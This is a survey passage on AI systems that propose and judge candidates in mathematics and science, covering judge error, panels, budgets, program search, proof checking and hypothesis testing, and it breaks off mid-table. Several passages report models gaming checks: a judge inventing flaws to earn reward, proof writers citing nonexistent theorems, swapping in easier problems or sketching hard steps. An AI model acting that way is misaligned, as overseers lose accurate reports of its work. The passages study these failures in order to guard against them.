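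The winner's quality keeps rising as the pool grows if the judge's errors are normally distributed, but it can stop rising or fall with other kinds of error. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the case where true quality has an upper limit and the judge's error does not depend on true quality.

| Distribution of errors | Winner's quality as the pool grows |
|---|---|
| Normal | Rises towards the best possible |
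| Laplace, where large errors are more common | Rises to a plateau |
| Heavy-tailed, where very large errors are more common still | Eventually falls back to that of an average candidate |

A bad candidate needs a larger error from the judge than a good one does to reach the same extreme score. If errors are normally distributed, the larger error is so much rarer that an extreme score is good evidence of high quality. If errors are heavy-tailed, the larger error is almost as likely as the smaller one, so an extreme score is mainly evidence that the judge made an extreme mistake. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) had earlier proved that selection can reach arbitrarily high true quality when errors are light-tailed and true quality has no upper limit.

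Errors can do more harm when they are larger for some hypotheses than for others. If a judge scores good hypotheses consistently but gives vague ones anything from 2 to 10, the highest scores will mostly go to vague hypotheses. In a large enough pool, the winner can then be worse than a random pick, even if the errors are normally distributed. This can happen even when the judge's overall accuracy is high. In one of Gui and colleagues' simulations, larger pools eventually made the choice worse although the judge's ranking accuracy was 83 per cent. With 64 candidates, the winner comes from the top 1 per cent of the score distribution about half the time, so a fault confined to that 1 per cent can affect many choices while hardly changing the judge's average accuracy.

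Such failures were rare in the real data that Gui and colleagues examined. Across 65 pairings of a reward model with a type of task, with 32 answers to each question, the only failures at the top of the ranking were in code generation. But tests with 32 answers don't show what would happen with thousands. Cobbe and colleagues' verifier began to choose worse answers only beyond about 400 candidates. In Reddy and Karmakar's simplest experiment, a judge that scored programs only by which instructions they contained made its best choices with about 512 candidates and much worse ones with 2,048, even though the scores it gave its winners kept rising. In a larger version of the experiment, quality levelled off instead.

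### Asking more judges

If judges made independent errors, asking several would help a lot. With three judges at t = 0.9 and f = 0.05, accepting a candidate only when at least two of them accept it would cut the false positive rate from 5 to 0.7 per cent and raise the acceptance rate for right answers from 90 to 97 per cent. With p at 0.01, the ceiling would rise from 15 to 58 per cent.

Real judges often make the same errors. Iyengar studied eight model judges on answers to MATH-500 and found that, for a third of the 11,015 wrong answers, at least six of the eight accepted the answer. A majority vote makes a mistake on those answers more certain.

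Let t_k and f_k be the rates at which a majority vote of k verdicts accepts right and wrong answers, respectively. Iyengar proves that replacing one verdict with a majority vote of k lowers the ceiling exactly when f_k/f_1 > t_k/t_1, that is, when voting multiplies the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right answers.

He gives an example in which 40 per cent of candidates are right. Of the wrong ones, 60 per cent fool a judge three times in four, and the rest fool it one time in 20. A single judge then accepts 47 per cent of wrong answers, and a very large panel accepts 60 per cent, because it accepts all of the more deceptive ones. If every judge accepts the same 90 per cent of right answers and rejects the others, the panel accepts no more right answers than a single judge does, and the ceiling falls from 56 to 50 per cent. But if each judge has a 60 per cent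 chance of accepting any right answer, the panel accepts all of them, and the ceiling rises from 46 to 53 per cent.

Both kinds of result occurred in the real data. On MATH-500, using nine verdicts instead of one multiplied the acceptance rate of wrong answers by 1.05 and that of right answers by 1.03, and the success rate hardly changed. On GPQA, it multiplied the acceptance rate of wrong answers by 0.75 and that of right answers by 1.07, and the success rate rose by 1.2 percentage points with four candidates and 4.8 points with 64.

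A formula from survey statistics treats k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ as equivalent to k/(1 + (k − 1)φ) independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 2.6.

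All nine judges were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 questions. If their errors had been independent, this would have been expected on fewer than one question. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 91 per cent of the time. Its majority verdict was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single judge. On two similar sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Identifying the best judge requires questions with known answers, so a panel can still be a reasonable choice without them.

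More judging can still help when the errors are random. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) improved selection by repeating evaluations, using a finer scoring scale and judging each criterion separately.

### Dividing a budget between proposing and judging

When the system picks at random among accepted candidates, it should stop generating as soon as the judge accepts one, because further candidates cannot raise the chance of success, which already equals the judge's precision. In Iyengar's simulations on programming tasks, stopping early saved 5 to 25 per cent of the budget and left the success rate about the same. Using the saved budget on unsolved tasks raised the success rate by about half a percentage point.

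If an accurate but expensive final test is available, such as a laboratory experiment, the judge's job is to decide which candidates deserve it. Let c_g be the cost of producing and judging a candidate and c_v the cost of a test. On average it takes 1/a candidates to find a right one that passes the judge, and a share s of candidates go to the test. The expected cost of one confirmed success is therefore:

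cost = (c_g + s × c_v)/a

The table applies this to the zinc example, where 5 per cent of candidates are right. The zinc judge accepts 60 per cent of right candidates and 10 per cent of wrong ones. The stricter judge accepts 30 per cent of right candidates and 1 per cent of wrong ones. Costs are in multiples of c_g.

| Cost of one test | Test everything | Zinc judge | Stricter judge |
|---|---|---|---|
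| 1 | 40 | 38 | 68 |
| 10 | 220 | 75 | 83 |
| 1,000 | 20,020 | 4,200 | 1,700 |

When tests are cheap, judging saves almost nothing and a strict judge throws away good candidates. When tests are expensive, the stricter judge is by far the best option, even though it rejects 70 per cent of the right hypotheses, because the proposer can write more at little cost. This works only if the new candidates differ from the earlier ones. At a test cost of 1,000, making proposals free would save less than 1 per cent with the zinc judge, while halving that judge's false positive rate would save 38 per cent.

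In *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026) prove that the policy with the lowest expected total cost tests a candidate when its chance of passing is above a break-even threshold τ and discards it otherwise. That expected cost is c_v/τ, where c_v is the cost of one test. When generating a candidate costs less, τ rises, because replacing a discarded candidate adds less to the total.

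Finding τ requires the relationship between scores and the chance of passing, which is seldom known. Dughmi and colleagues therefore designed a method that starts with a few candidates and tests only the highest-ranked, then enlarges both the pool and the number of tests until a candidate passes. They prove that it uses at most 154 times the ideal amount of resources on average if higher-scoring candidates are never less likely to pass. In practice, it did far better than this guarantee. On problems with at least one right answer in the pool, it used 2.9 times less in mathematics and 5.5 times less in programming than the most economical fixed split that always succeeded.

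The compute used for judging also matters. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) found that models that only output a score were more practical under realistic compute budgets than judges that write out their reasoning.

When there is no reliable final test, Iyengar recommends measuring the proposer and judge on a small set of questions with known answers, then using the success formula to choose a plan. This method came within 0.8 percentage points of the best plan in hindsight, while every fixed rule he tried lost at least 2.5 points in at least one case. Always using the strongest model lost about 12 points in mathematics, because a small budget was not enough for even one answer. Asking for nine verdicts on every answer was never the best plan.

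How strict the judge should be also depended on the number of attempts. In a test on real software bugs, a model judge rejected any fix it rated less than 50 per cent likely to work. With one attempt per bug, this lowered the share fixed from 32.5 to 25.1 per cent, because there was no second attempt to replace a good fix the judge had rejected. Iyengar's planner used no judge for one attempt, a lenient one for two and a stricter one for four or more.

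Using Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B together as proposers added only 1.6 points, because they tended to fail on the same mathematics problems. The gain would have been 5 points if their failures had been independent.

These plans are only as good as the trial questions. When Iyengar used results from older software agents to predict those of newer ones, every forecasting method failed badly with small samples. A laboratory would need experimental results for past hypotheses from its current proposer, both those the judge accepted and those it rejected. Laboratories rarely test the rejected ones, so t and f are usually unknown.

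## What happens when proposals can be proved or run?

Exact checkers can test programs and formal proofs with little compute. But most proofs are still written in ordinary language, and a model or a human reader judges those.

### Programs scored by running them

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, searches for a program that builds the answer rather than for the answer itself. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain et al., 2023) applied it to the cap set problem. A cap set is a collection of lists of n digits, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three lists add up to a multiple of three in every position. For example, 01, 11 and 21 cannot all belong to one, because both positions add up to 3. The problem is to find the largest cap set for each n, and mathematicians know its exact size only up to n = 6. For n = 8, there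 are around 3^1,600 possibilities.

People supply two pieces of code. One is a skeleton, which starts with an empty collection and keeps adding the list with the highest priority that the rule allows. The other is an evaluator, which measures the finished cap set. The language model writes only the function that assigns the priorities. FunSearch starts with a function that gives every list the same priority, then repeats this loop:

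1. The software picks two earlier programs from a database, favouring short ones with high scores.
2. It puts them in a prompt as version 0 and version 1, with the better one second, and adds the opening line of version 2.
3. The model writes the rest of version 2.
4. The evaluator runs the new program. If the program crashes, takes too long or gives an invalid result, the software discards it. Otherwise the program goes into the database with its score.

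The database is divided into "islands" that evolve independently, to keep the programs from becoming too similar. Periodically, the software empties the worst half of the islands and restarts each with a copy of a top program from one of the remaining islands.

After about a million samples, FunSearch had a program that builds a cap set of 512 lists for n = 8, up from the previous record of 496. The result is easy to check because any two lists in the set have exactly one partner that would complete a forbidden triple, so a computer only has to look for that partner in the set for each of the 130,816 pairs.

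The programs were also useful to read. One of them, written for a related problem, raised a lower bound on the growth rate of cap sets from 2.2180 to 2.2184. Romera-Paredes and colleagues noticed that this program treated the digits symmetrically in four groups of three, and used the symmetry to build much larger objects of the same kind.

AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar loop but can change a whole codebase instead of one function. It has two proposers, a fast Gemini Flash model that explores many ideas and a stronger Gemini Pro model that contributes better ones (Google DeepMind, 2025). AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The textbook method takes 64, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. *AlphaEvolve* reports improvements to 14 matrix multiplication algorithms in all.

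Several groups have since built open versions. *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) used a similar system to study how many 1s a grid of 0s and 1s can hold without containing certain patterns. The paper contrasts this approach with TTT-Discover, which retrains the proposer on the problem it is trying to solve. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) cites AdaEvolve and EvoX, two systems from early 2026.

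### Is this more than guessing and checking?

In *Why can't language models come up with new ideas?*, Goedecke objects that such systems are too much like random search. A random number generator connected to a program that tests for primes will find new primes, but nobody would call the generator clever.

Random guessing works for primes because they are common. About one in 230 hundred-digit numbers is prime. A random collection of 512 lists of eight digits averages about 3,400 forbidden triples, whereas a cap set contains none. But this comparison overstates FunSearch's achievement, because people wrote the skeleton that rules out forbidden triples. With that skeleton, even random priorities would produce a valid cap set, though probably a much smaller one.

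Experiments that weaken or change the proposer show more clearly what it contributes. For FunSearch, Romera-Paredes and colleagues chose a fast model over a more capable one, and found that their results did not depend much on the choice of model, provided it had been trained on enough code. Including two earlier programs in the prompt worked better than including one. FunSearch therefore needed a proposer that could write sensible code and build on earlier attempts, but not an especially capable one.

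In an ablation in *The Little Scientist* (2026), making the proposer work more like a scientist gave no improvement over a minimal loop. The agent had to state a hypothesis for each change to a program, predict the result and fill in a worksheet comparing the prediction with what happened.

Better ideas can also help, however. In *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025), evolution alone raised a program's score only from 0.791 to 0.797 in 100 rounds. Adding a stage that researched ideas before writing code produced clear improvements. Goedecke is right that the results depend heavily on selection, but the proposer's knowledge of code and of the subject determines which candidates are available to select.

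Many of the newer results in mathematics are proofs, and evolutionary search is harder to apply to them. It needs a score that improves gradually, as it does when a cap set program gets slightly better, but a single fatal gap makes a whole proof invalid.

### Proofs judged in ordinary language

In Aletheia, a mathematics agent from Google DeepMind, a Gemini model writes a proof in ordinary language and a model judge looks for flaws. The judge can reach three verdicts, according to *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026). If the judge finds the proof correct, Aletheia returns it. If the proof needs minor fixes, a reviser edits it and sends it back to the judge. If it is critically flawed, the proposer starts again. Aletheia can also report that it has failed, which saves researchers from reading a bad proof. *Towards Autonomous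 Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that Aletheia produced a research paper in arithmetic geometry without human intervention.

A larger test used problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. In December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran Aletheia on the 700 problems that Thomas Bloom's public database of Erdős problems still listed as open.

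| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Problems listed as open | 700 |
| Answers that Aletheia's judge considered potentially correct | 212 |
| Answers that people could clearly grade as right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct and addressing the intended question | 13 |
| Apparently new | 4 |

The judge rejected 488 answers, which saved people from reading them, but nobody knows how many of those were correct. Of the gradable answers it passed, 31.5 per cent were technically correct, including the 6.5 per cent that also addressed the intended question. The other 68.5 per cent were fundamentally flawed.

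A team of mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant fields, quickly narrowed the answers to 27, which specialists then examined. Even human graders sometimes disagreed. Four of the five mathematicians who graded Aletheia's first solution to problem 1051 accepted it, but the fifth rejected it because an important step relied on unnamed "standard comparison theorems". They discussed the solution but did not reach agreement.

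Fifty of the 63 technically correct answers solved a version of the problem that Erdős did not intend, and these versions were often trivial. Nobody had given Aletheia the database's conventions, so it sometimes chose the wrong meaning of a technical term. Of the 13 meaningful answers, five identified solutions already in the literature. Aletheia worked out another four itself, but people later found that those problems had been solved before. The remaining four appeared to be new, although two solved only part of a problem.

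### A stricter judge

An, Ye and colleagues (2026) built *QED* to prevent errors they had seen language models make in research mathematics. Models invented citations, wrote "clearly" in place of the hard step and changed the problem into an easier one. They also tended to accept their own arguments, so *QED* uses a separate judge that receives only the problem and the finished proof.

The judge first compares the proof's claim with the original problem word by word, and automatically rejects the proof if a condition has changed or the conclusion is weaker. It then looks up every cited theorem and confirms that the source contains the exact statement. Only proofs that pass these checks get a line-by-line review. The proposer must mark the hardest original steps and write them out in full, and the judge rejects vague language in those passages.

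In one configuration using GPT-5.5, the judge accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and experts confirmed all 17. QED reports this as a false positive rate of zero out of 17, but it actually measures precision, the share of accepted proofs that are correct. If the 17 were independent, the 95 per cent lower confidence bound on precision would be about 84 per cent. They were probably not fully independent, because the 214 candidates covered only 18 research projects, some with several attempts. Experts did not systematically review the rejected proofs, so the result does not show how many correct proofs the judge rejected.

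QED solved five of the 18 projects, for roughly $50 to $1,000 each. Experts considered three of the five comparable to work in established specialist journals. In small ablations on two of the solved problems, GPT-5.5 Pro alone produced no complete proof in ten attempts. When the proposer no longer had to mark the hard steps, it proved the easier half of each result and only sketched the harder half. It also changed strategy repeatedly unless a separate agent had written a plan.

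### Training a judge to find real errors

QED gets its strictness from instructions and separate roles. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a judge instead. They collected 17,503 contest problems, had a model write proofs, and asked experts to score a sample: 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor gaps and 0 for one with fundamental flaws. The judge learned to write a criticism of each proof and predict the expert's score.

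Rewarding the score alone left a loophole. The judge could correctly give a bad proof 0 while inventing the flaws in its criticism. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second judge, also on expert ratings, to check whether the flaws existed and justified the score. The first judge's reward became:

reward = (1 − |S′ − S|) × M

Here S is the expert's score for the proof, S′ is the judge's score and M is the second judge's rating of the criticism, from 0 to 1. An accurate score supported by an invented flaw now receives little or no reward. On proofs not used in training, the average rating of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores remained as accurate as before. However, those ratings came from the second judge, and training had rewarded the first judge for writing criticisms that the second judge rated highly.

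The proposer learned from both kinds of judgement. It had to write a proof, criticise it and score it. If its output had the right format, its reward was:

reward = 0.76 × S + 0.24 × (1 − |S′ − S|) × M

In this formula, S is the trained judge's score for the proof, S′ is the proposer's own score and M is the rating of its self-criticism. A complete proof with an accurate self-assessment earns 1. A worthless proof earns 0 if the proposer scores it as perfect, but 0.24 if the proposer scores it 0 and describes its flaws correctly. The proposer therefore earns the most by finding and fixing errors before it finishes, and still earns something for accurately reporting errors it cannot fix.

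As the proposer improved, its errors became harder to spot, so Shao and colleagues judged each new proof many times and used the second judge to filter the criticisms. If enough valid criticisms supported the lowest score, that score became the proof's label for further training. If no valid criticisms remained, the proof was labelled with a score of 1. These automatic labels replaced human ones in the last two rounds of training. They agreed well with experts in quality checks, but a proof with a flaw that every judging run missed would have entered the training data labelled as correct.

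For the hardest problems, the system started with 64 proofs and judged each 64 times. It then revised the best ones using the criticisms, stopping when a proof passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds. Human experts graded the final proofs. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90.

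Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) say in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* that this takes thousands of model calls for a single olympiad problem. They propose rejecting a proof as soon as any check finds a flaw, and examining smaller and smaller pieces of the proofs that survive. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, the method raised the share of flawed proofs detected from about 66 to 82 per cent, but lowered the share of correct proofs accepted from 92 to 85 per cent. A majority vote hardly helped, because most checks miss a subtle error and outvote the few that find it.

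Some of the mistakes attributed to this strictness were errors in the human grading. When Huang and colleagues reviewed ten proofs that Gemini 3 Pro Preview had supposedly rejected by mistake, eight contained critical errors that the human graders had missed.

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes another way to judge proofs strictly without rejecting too many good ones. OSVerify, which Liu helped build, applies the generate-and-judge idea to judging. One agent proposes possible errors, and another decides whether each is real and serious. The table compares methods that used the same small model on 108 solutions to Putnam problems, with each method allowed to reject at most 5 per cent of correct solutions.

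| Method | Wrong solutions rejected (%) |
|---|---|
| One model judge | 0 |
| Vote among 16 verdicts | 38.4 |
| OSVerify | 70.4 |
| OSVerify with a trained second agent | 89.6 |

The zero means the single judge could meet the 5 per cent limit only by accepting everything. OSVerify also found an error in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory, after twelve rounds of checking by stronger models had found none.

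Small error rates become serious when a long proof depends on many intermediate results. Danus, another system that Liu describes, has several proposers work in parallel. When a model judge accepts a statement, Danus saves it as a fact for the other proposers to use. On one problem about matroids, which are abstract models of independence, it saved 3,157 facts in about five days, and the main theorem depended on 499 of them. If each fact had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong, all 499 would be right 61 per cent of the time. With a 1 per cent chance, they would all be right less than 1 per cent of the time.

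### Proofs that a computer can check

Formal proof prevents errors from accumulating in this way. In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, people or models write the definitions, the theorem and the proof in a precise language. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the rules, so a proof with 499 intermediate results is as secure as a proof with one.

An October 2026 release from OpenAI shows how much mathematics now needs checking. An unreleased model attempted about 4,000 problems, and OpenAI published 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 of those problems, about 9 per cent. It withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, October 2026). It revised 14 others within days, according to Liu. About 45 per cent of the manuscripts came with computer-checkable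 proof code (Xena Project, *...and the proof is checked in Lean*, November 2026).

Readers or model judges have to check the rest. Liu reports that OSVerify examined 11 of OpenAI's manuscripts and found a significant mistake in each. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, but the main conclusions still held after the corrections. A strict model judge was useful here, even though it could not guarantee that the corrected proofs had no other errors.

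Generate-and-judge systems are also starting to translate ordinary proofs into Lean. *Turing Agent* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked at the 121 theoretical computer science problems in OpenAI's collection. Lean had not fully verified the results for 22 of them, and the system completed the verification for three.

Turing Agent first translates the theorem and compares the translation with the original. Other agents then split the proof into smaller claims. Lean must confirm that these claims together imply the larger result before the agents work on them, so that they don't waste effort on claims that don't fit together. Lean's error messages guide the next attempt at each claim. One of the three proofs needed about a hundred intermediate claims.

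The agents did not always follow the original argument. Where a proof needed a number at least as large as both A and B, for instance, an agent might choose A + B + 1 instead of the larger of the two, because that made the later inequalities easier to check. Passing Lean's check therefore does not show that every step in the original manuscript was right.

### Does the formal statement mean what people think?

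A proof can pass Lean's kernel and still establish the wrong statement, because small conventions can change what a formula means. For example, subtraction on Lean's natural numbers can't return a negative number, so 3 − 5 equals 0. A formula copied symbol by symbol from a paper may therefore mean something different in Lean.

Chen and colleagues measured how often translation goes wrong on 143 problems in theoretical computer science. Almost all of Turing Agent's formal statements passed Lean's checks for syntax and types, but only 57 to 62 per cent were faithful to the original problems. General-purpose coding agents using the same models did worse. A system that counted every statement Lean accepted as a success would greatly overestimate its accuracy.

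In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force, with about 230,000 lines of Lean. Liu notes a dispute over whether the formal statement captured the informal one. Someone who understands the subject still has to read the theorem and its definitions, though that is much less work than reading the whole proof.

Sometimes the original question is unclear or wrong. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes a problem that GPT-5.2 Pro and a Lean-based system called Aristotle solved. The database's wording was vague, and it was unclear which version Erdős had intended. Problem 75 was a harder case. Aletheia correctly solved the problem as the database stated it. The database had copied it accurately from a 1995 paper by Erdős, but Erdős had misstated the problem there, so a faithful translation into Lean would have preserved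 the mistake.

### Is the result new, and does it matter?

Feng and colleagues spent longer checking whether Aletheia's solutions were already known than on any other part of their study. They initially counted nine new solutions, but the count fell to four as they and outside experts found earlier work, and it could fall further. *From Solvers to Research*, a survey published in July 2026, still gives five.

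Some of the earlier solutions were in unlikely places. A passing remark in a 1981 paper had answered problem 1089, apparently without its authors realising that Erdős had asked the question. Problem 397 was a variant of one from a 2012 Chinese team selection test. Feng and colleagues warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces an argument from its training data without identifying the source. They found no signs of copying in Aletheia's reasoning for the rediscovered solutions, but this could not rule out an indirect influence from training. Lean cannot detect copying, because a copied proof is just as valid as an original one.

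A new result may also be unimportant. Feng and colleagues' experts judged that none of the four new solutions would merit a research paper on its own, and that some were at the level of student exercises. They concluded that the problems had remained open because few people had paid attention to them. Problem 1051 was the most interesting of the four, and people later worked with Aletheia and another Gemini system to generalise its solution in a paper.

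A system may also miss the wider importance of its results. Liu describes how Rethlas, a system with one proposer and one judge, disproved a 2017 conjecture about polynomials associated with matroids in about five hours. The prompt covered only that conjecture. Human mathematicians turned the counterexample into a general method and used it to disprove a second conjecture, a connection Rethlas had not identified.

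In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom designed a test that settles many of these questions in advance. Bloom chose 68 problems, for their mathematical interest and difficulty, from 652 Erdős problems that were still open in August 2026. A system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with a budget of 300 dollars per problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 3 per cent, or two of the 68 problems.

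## What happens when data can test the proposals?

Anyone with enough headlines and click counts can test whether headlines expressing surprise attract more clicks, though nobody can prove it in Lean. For questions like this, a language model can state a hypothesis in words and a second step can check it against existing data. Each check takes little computing, so a system can run hundreds.

### Describing how two sets of texts differ

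*Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) presented an early system of this kind, which described how one collection of texts differs from another. The proposer, GPT-3, could process only a few texts at a time, so each prompt contained five from each collection and asked for a difference. The prompts produced 60 candidate descriptions, such as "is more positive". The judge, a question-answering model, took one text from each collection and decided whether a description fitted the first better than the second. Each description's score was its accuracy over 400 random pairs, and the system returned the top five.

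Zhong and colleagues tried this on 54 pairs of collections that people had already described. With a small GPT-3 model and no judge, one of the five descriptions came close to the human one in 7 per cent of cases. This rose to 31 per cent with the judge, 61 per cent after the proposer was trained, and 76 per cent with a larger proposer. The system also revealed a mistake by researchers who had been using one data set to test whether models could recognise subjective sentences. It correctly described the data set's two halves as film reviews and plot summaries.

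Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, describe a later version that takes account of what the user wants to know, such as how the side effects of two drugs differ. They gave the system half of the texts and kept the other half to check its findings. They defined a description's validity as the share of texts in collection A that fit it minus the share in collection B. On artificial problems with a known difference, GPT-4 found the difference 8 per cent of the time on its own and 27 per cent of the time with a judge.

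The judge's estimates of validity had a rank correlation of 0.71 with people's, but they could be much too high. The judge estimated that reviews of Air Canada's low-cost subsidiary mentioned a lack of legroom more often than reviews of the main airline by 38 percentage points, while people put the difference at 16. Even when an estimate is correct, the reason for the difference can be unclear. Women's accounts of happy moments mentioned children or family more often than men's did, but Zhong and colleagues point out that women may simply mention other people more often.

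### Finding the pattern before the words

Both systems based each candidate on a small sample of texts. HypotheSAEs, which Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, first looks for patterns in the whole data set and uses a language model only to put them into words. It has three steps:

1. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, learns to rewrite each text's embedding as a long list of features and to reconstruct the embedding from them. Only a few features can be active for any one text, so each tends to correspond to a single recognisable idea.
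2. A regression selects the features that best predict the outcome, such as clicks.
3. A language model compares texts in which a selected feature is active with texts in which it is not, and describes the difference. That description is the hypothesis.

The description may fit the feature badly, so Movva and colleagues proved a limit on how much this can cost. Let S be the difference in average outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1, between texts with and without some property. Then:

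S(description) ≥ S(feature) − δ

δ = (1 − min(precision, recall)) / min(P(feature inactive), P(description does not fit))

Here, precision is the share of texts fitting the description that activate the feature, and recall is the share of texts activating the feature that fit the description. Suppose a feature is active in 5 per cent of headlines and S(feature) is 0.30. If precision is 0.9 and recall is 0.8, δ is about 0.21, so the description must separate the headlines by at least 0.09. The guarantee is weak unless the description is very accurate.

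On three real data sets, 45 of the 60 hypotheses from HypotheSAEs were statistically significant, compared with at most 24 for the earlier methods. HypotheSAEs was also more than ten times faster and cheaper, because one pass through the autoencoder computes every feature of a text, while a language model must check each hypothesis separately. In the headline data, mentioning surprise or shock predicted more engagement, and asking the reader a direct question predicted less.

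Such a pattern could still reflect the topic of the headlines. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends the second step so that researchers can account for chosen variables, such as topic or period, when selecting features.

### Explaining the parts of a neural network

Language models can also propose explanations of other language models. A neuron in such a model is a unit that computes one number, its activation, for each token. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 read passages marked with a neuron's activations and propose what the neuron responds to. GPT-4 then received only the explanation and new text, and predicted the activation at each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted activations s and the true ones a:

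score = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(aᵢ − ā) / √(Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ(aᵢ − ā)²)

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the neuron's activity, and 0 means they have no linear relationship to it. OpenAI published explanations for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. The vast majority scored poorly, and GPT-4's explanations were worse than people's, according to OpenAI's post of the same name.

A high score does not guarantee a correct explanation either. Bills and colleagues noticed that explanations were often too broad, and the choice of test passages can hide this error. Suppose a neuron responds only to the word "Canada", but the explanation is "names of countries". In a text of 1,000 tokens with 20 mentions of Canada and five of other countries, the explanation scores 0.89. With 80 mentions of other countries instead of five, the score falls to 0.43.

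One remedy is to look for counterexamples. OpenAI raised scores by having GPT-4 suggest texts that might contradict an explanation, then revise the explanation after seeing how the neuron responded. The precision term in Movva and colleagues' formula also shows when an explanation is too broad, since only 20 of the 100 country names in the second text activate the neuron. But even a perfect prediction of when a neuron is active does not show what it contributes to the model's output. Testing that requires changing the neuron's activity and measuring the effect.

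Researchers have since moved from single neurons, which are often hard to interpret, to sparse autoencoder features. A large model may have hundreds of millions of these. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) built an open system to explain them and introduced five new ways to score explanations. Predicting activations from an explanation is still common, and *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes it as part of the typical method.

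Sparse autoencoders have also had a series of disappointing results. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* that these results mostly come from tasks where researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change, and that the method is more useful for finding concepts nobody has thought of. For example, *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* compared the answers of leading models and found that Grok 4 was more careful to state its assumptions.

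### Correcting for many tests

A method for finding unexpected patterns has to test many possible patterns. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) therefore argues for pairing large-scale hypothesis generation with statistical tests designed for that many hypotheses.

The usual test produces a p-value, the probability of a result at least as strong as the one in the data if there is no real effect. Suppose a system tests 1,000 false hypotheses and accepts those with p-values below 5 per cent. About 50 will pass, and a reader who sees only those 50 will think the search was productive.

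The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 1,000 tests the threshold becomes 0.005 per cent, which keeps the chance of even one false finding to 5 per cent or less. It also rejects many true hypotheses. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict because it limits the expected share of findings that are false. It sorts the p-values of m tests from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which:

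p₍ₖ₎ ≤ (k/m) × q

It then accepts the first k hypotheses. If the tests are independent, the expected share of false findings is at most q.

The table shows the expected results for 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. It assumes normally distributed test results and effects strong enough to give each true hypothesis an 80 per cent chance of passing at the 5 per cent level.

| Rule | Approximate threshold for p | True hypotheses accepted | False hypotheses accepted |
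|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 5% | 80 | 45 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, q = 10% | 0.5% | 47 | 5 |
| Bonferroni | 0.005% | 8 | Fewer than 0.1 |

Zhong and colleagues selected 21 of the 3,296 findings from their 2023 system, had people check them on the unused half of the texts, and kept 13 after applying the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with q at 10 per cent. Correcting for only 21 tests is legitimate as long as the unused half played no part in the selection. Testing on new data also removes most findings that passed by chance. Of 1,000 false hypotheses, about 50 would pass a first test at the 5 per cent level, but only two or three of those would pass a second test on new data.

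A correction also depends on counting every test. An agent that tries several subgroups and statistical methods before reporting one p-value has run more tests than it reports.

### Combining several tests of one hypothesis

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, designed POPPER to test one hypothesis in several ways while limiting the chance of accepting it wrongly. One agent proposes a test using only descriptions of the available data, so it cannot choose a test for its result. A model judge discards tests that have little bearing on the hypothesis. Another agent then writes and runs the analysis and reports a p-value, which the software converts into an e-value:

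e = κ × p^(κ − 1), with κ between 0 and 1

The software multiplies the e-values and accepts the hypothesis once the product reaches 1/α, where α is the permitted error rate. If α is 10 per cent, the product must reach 10. In one example, POPPER tested whether the gene ZAP70 regulates production of interleukin-2, a signalling protein in the immune system. The published figures match κ = 0.5.

| Test | p-value | e-value | Product so far |
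|---|---|---|---|
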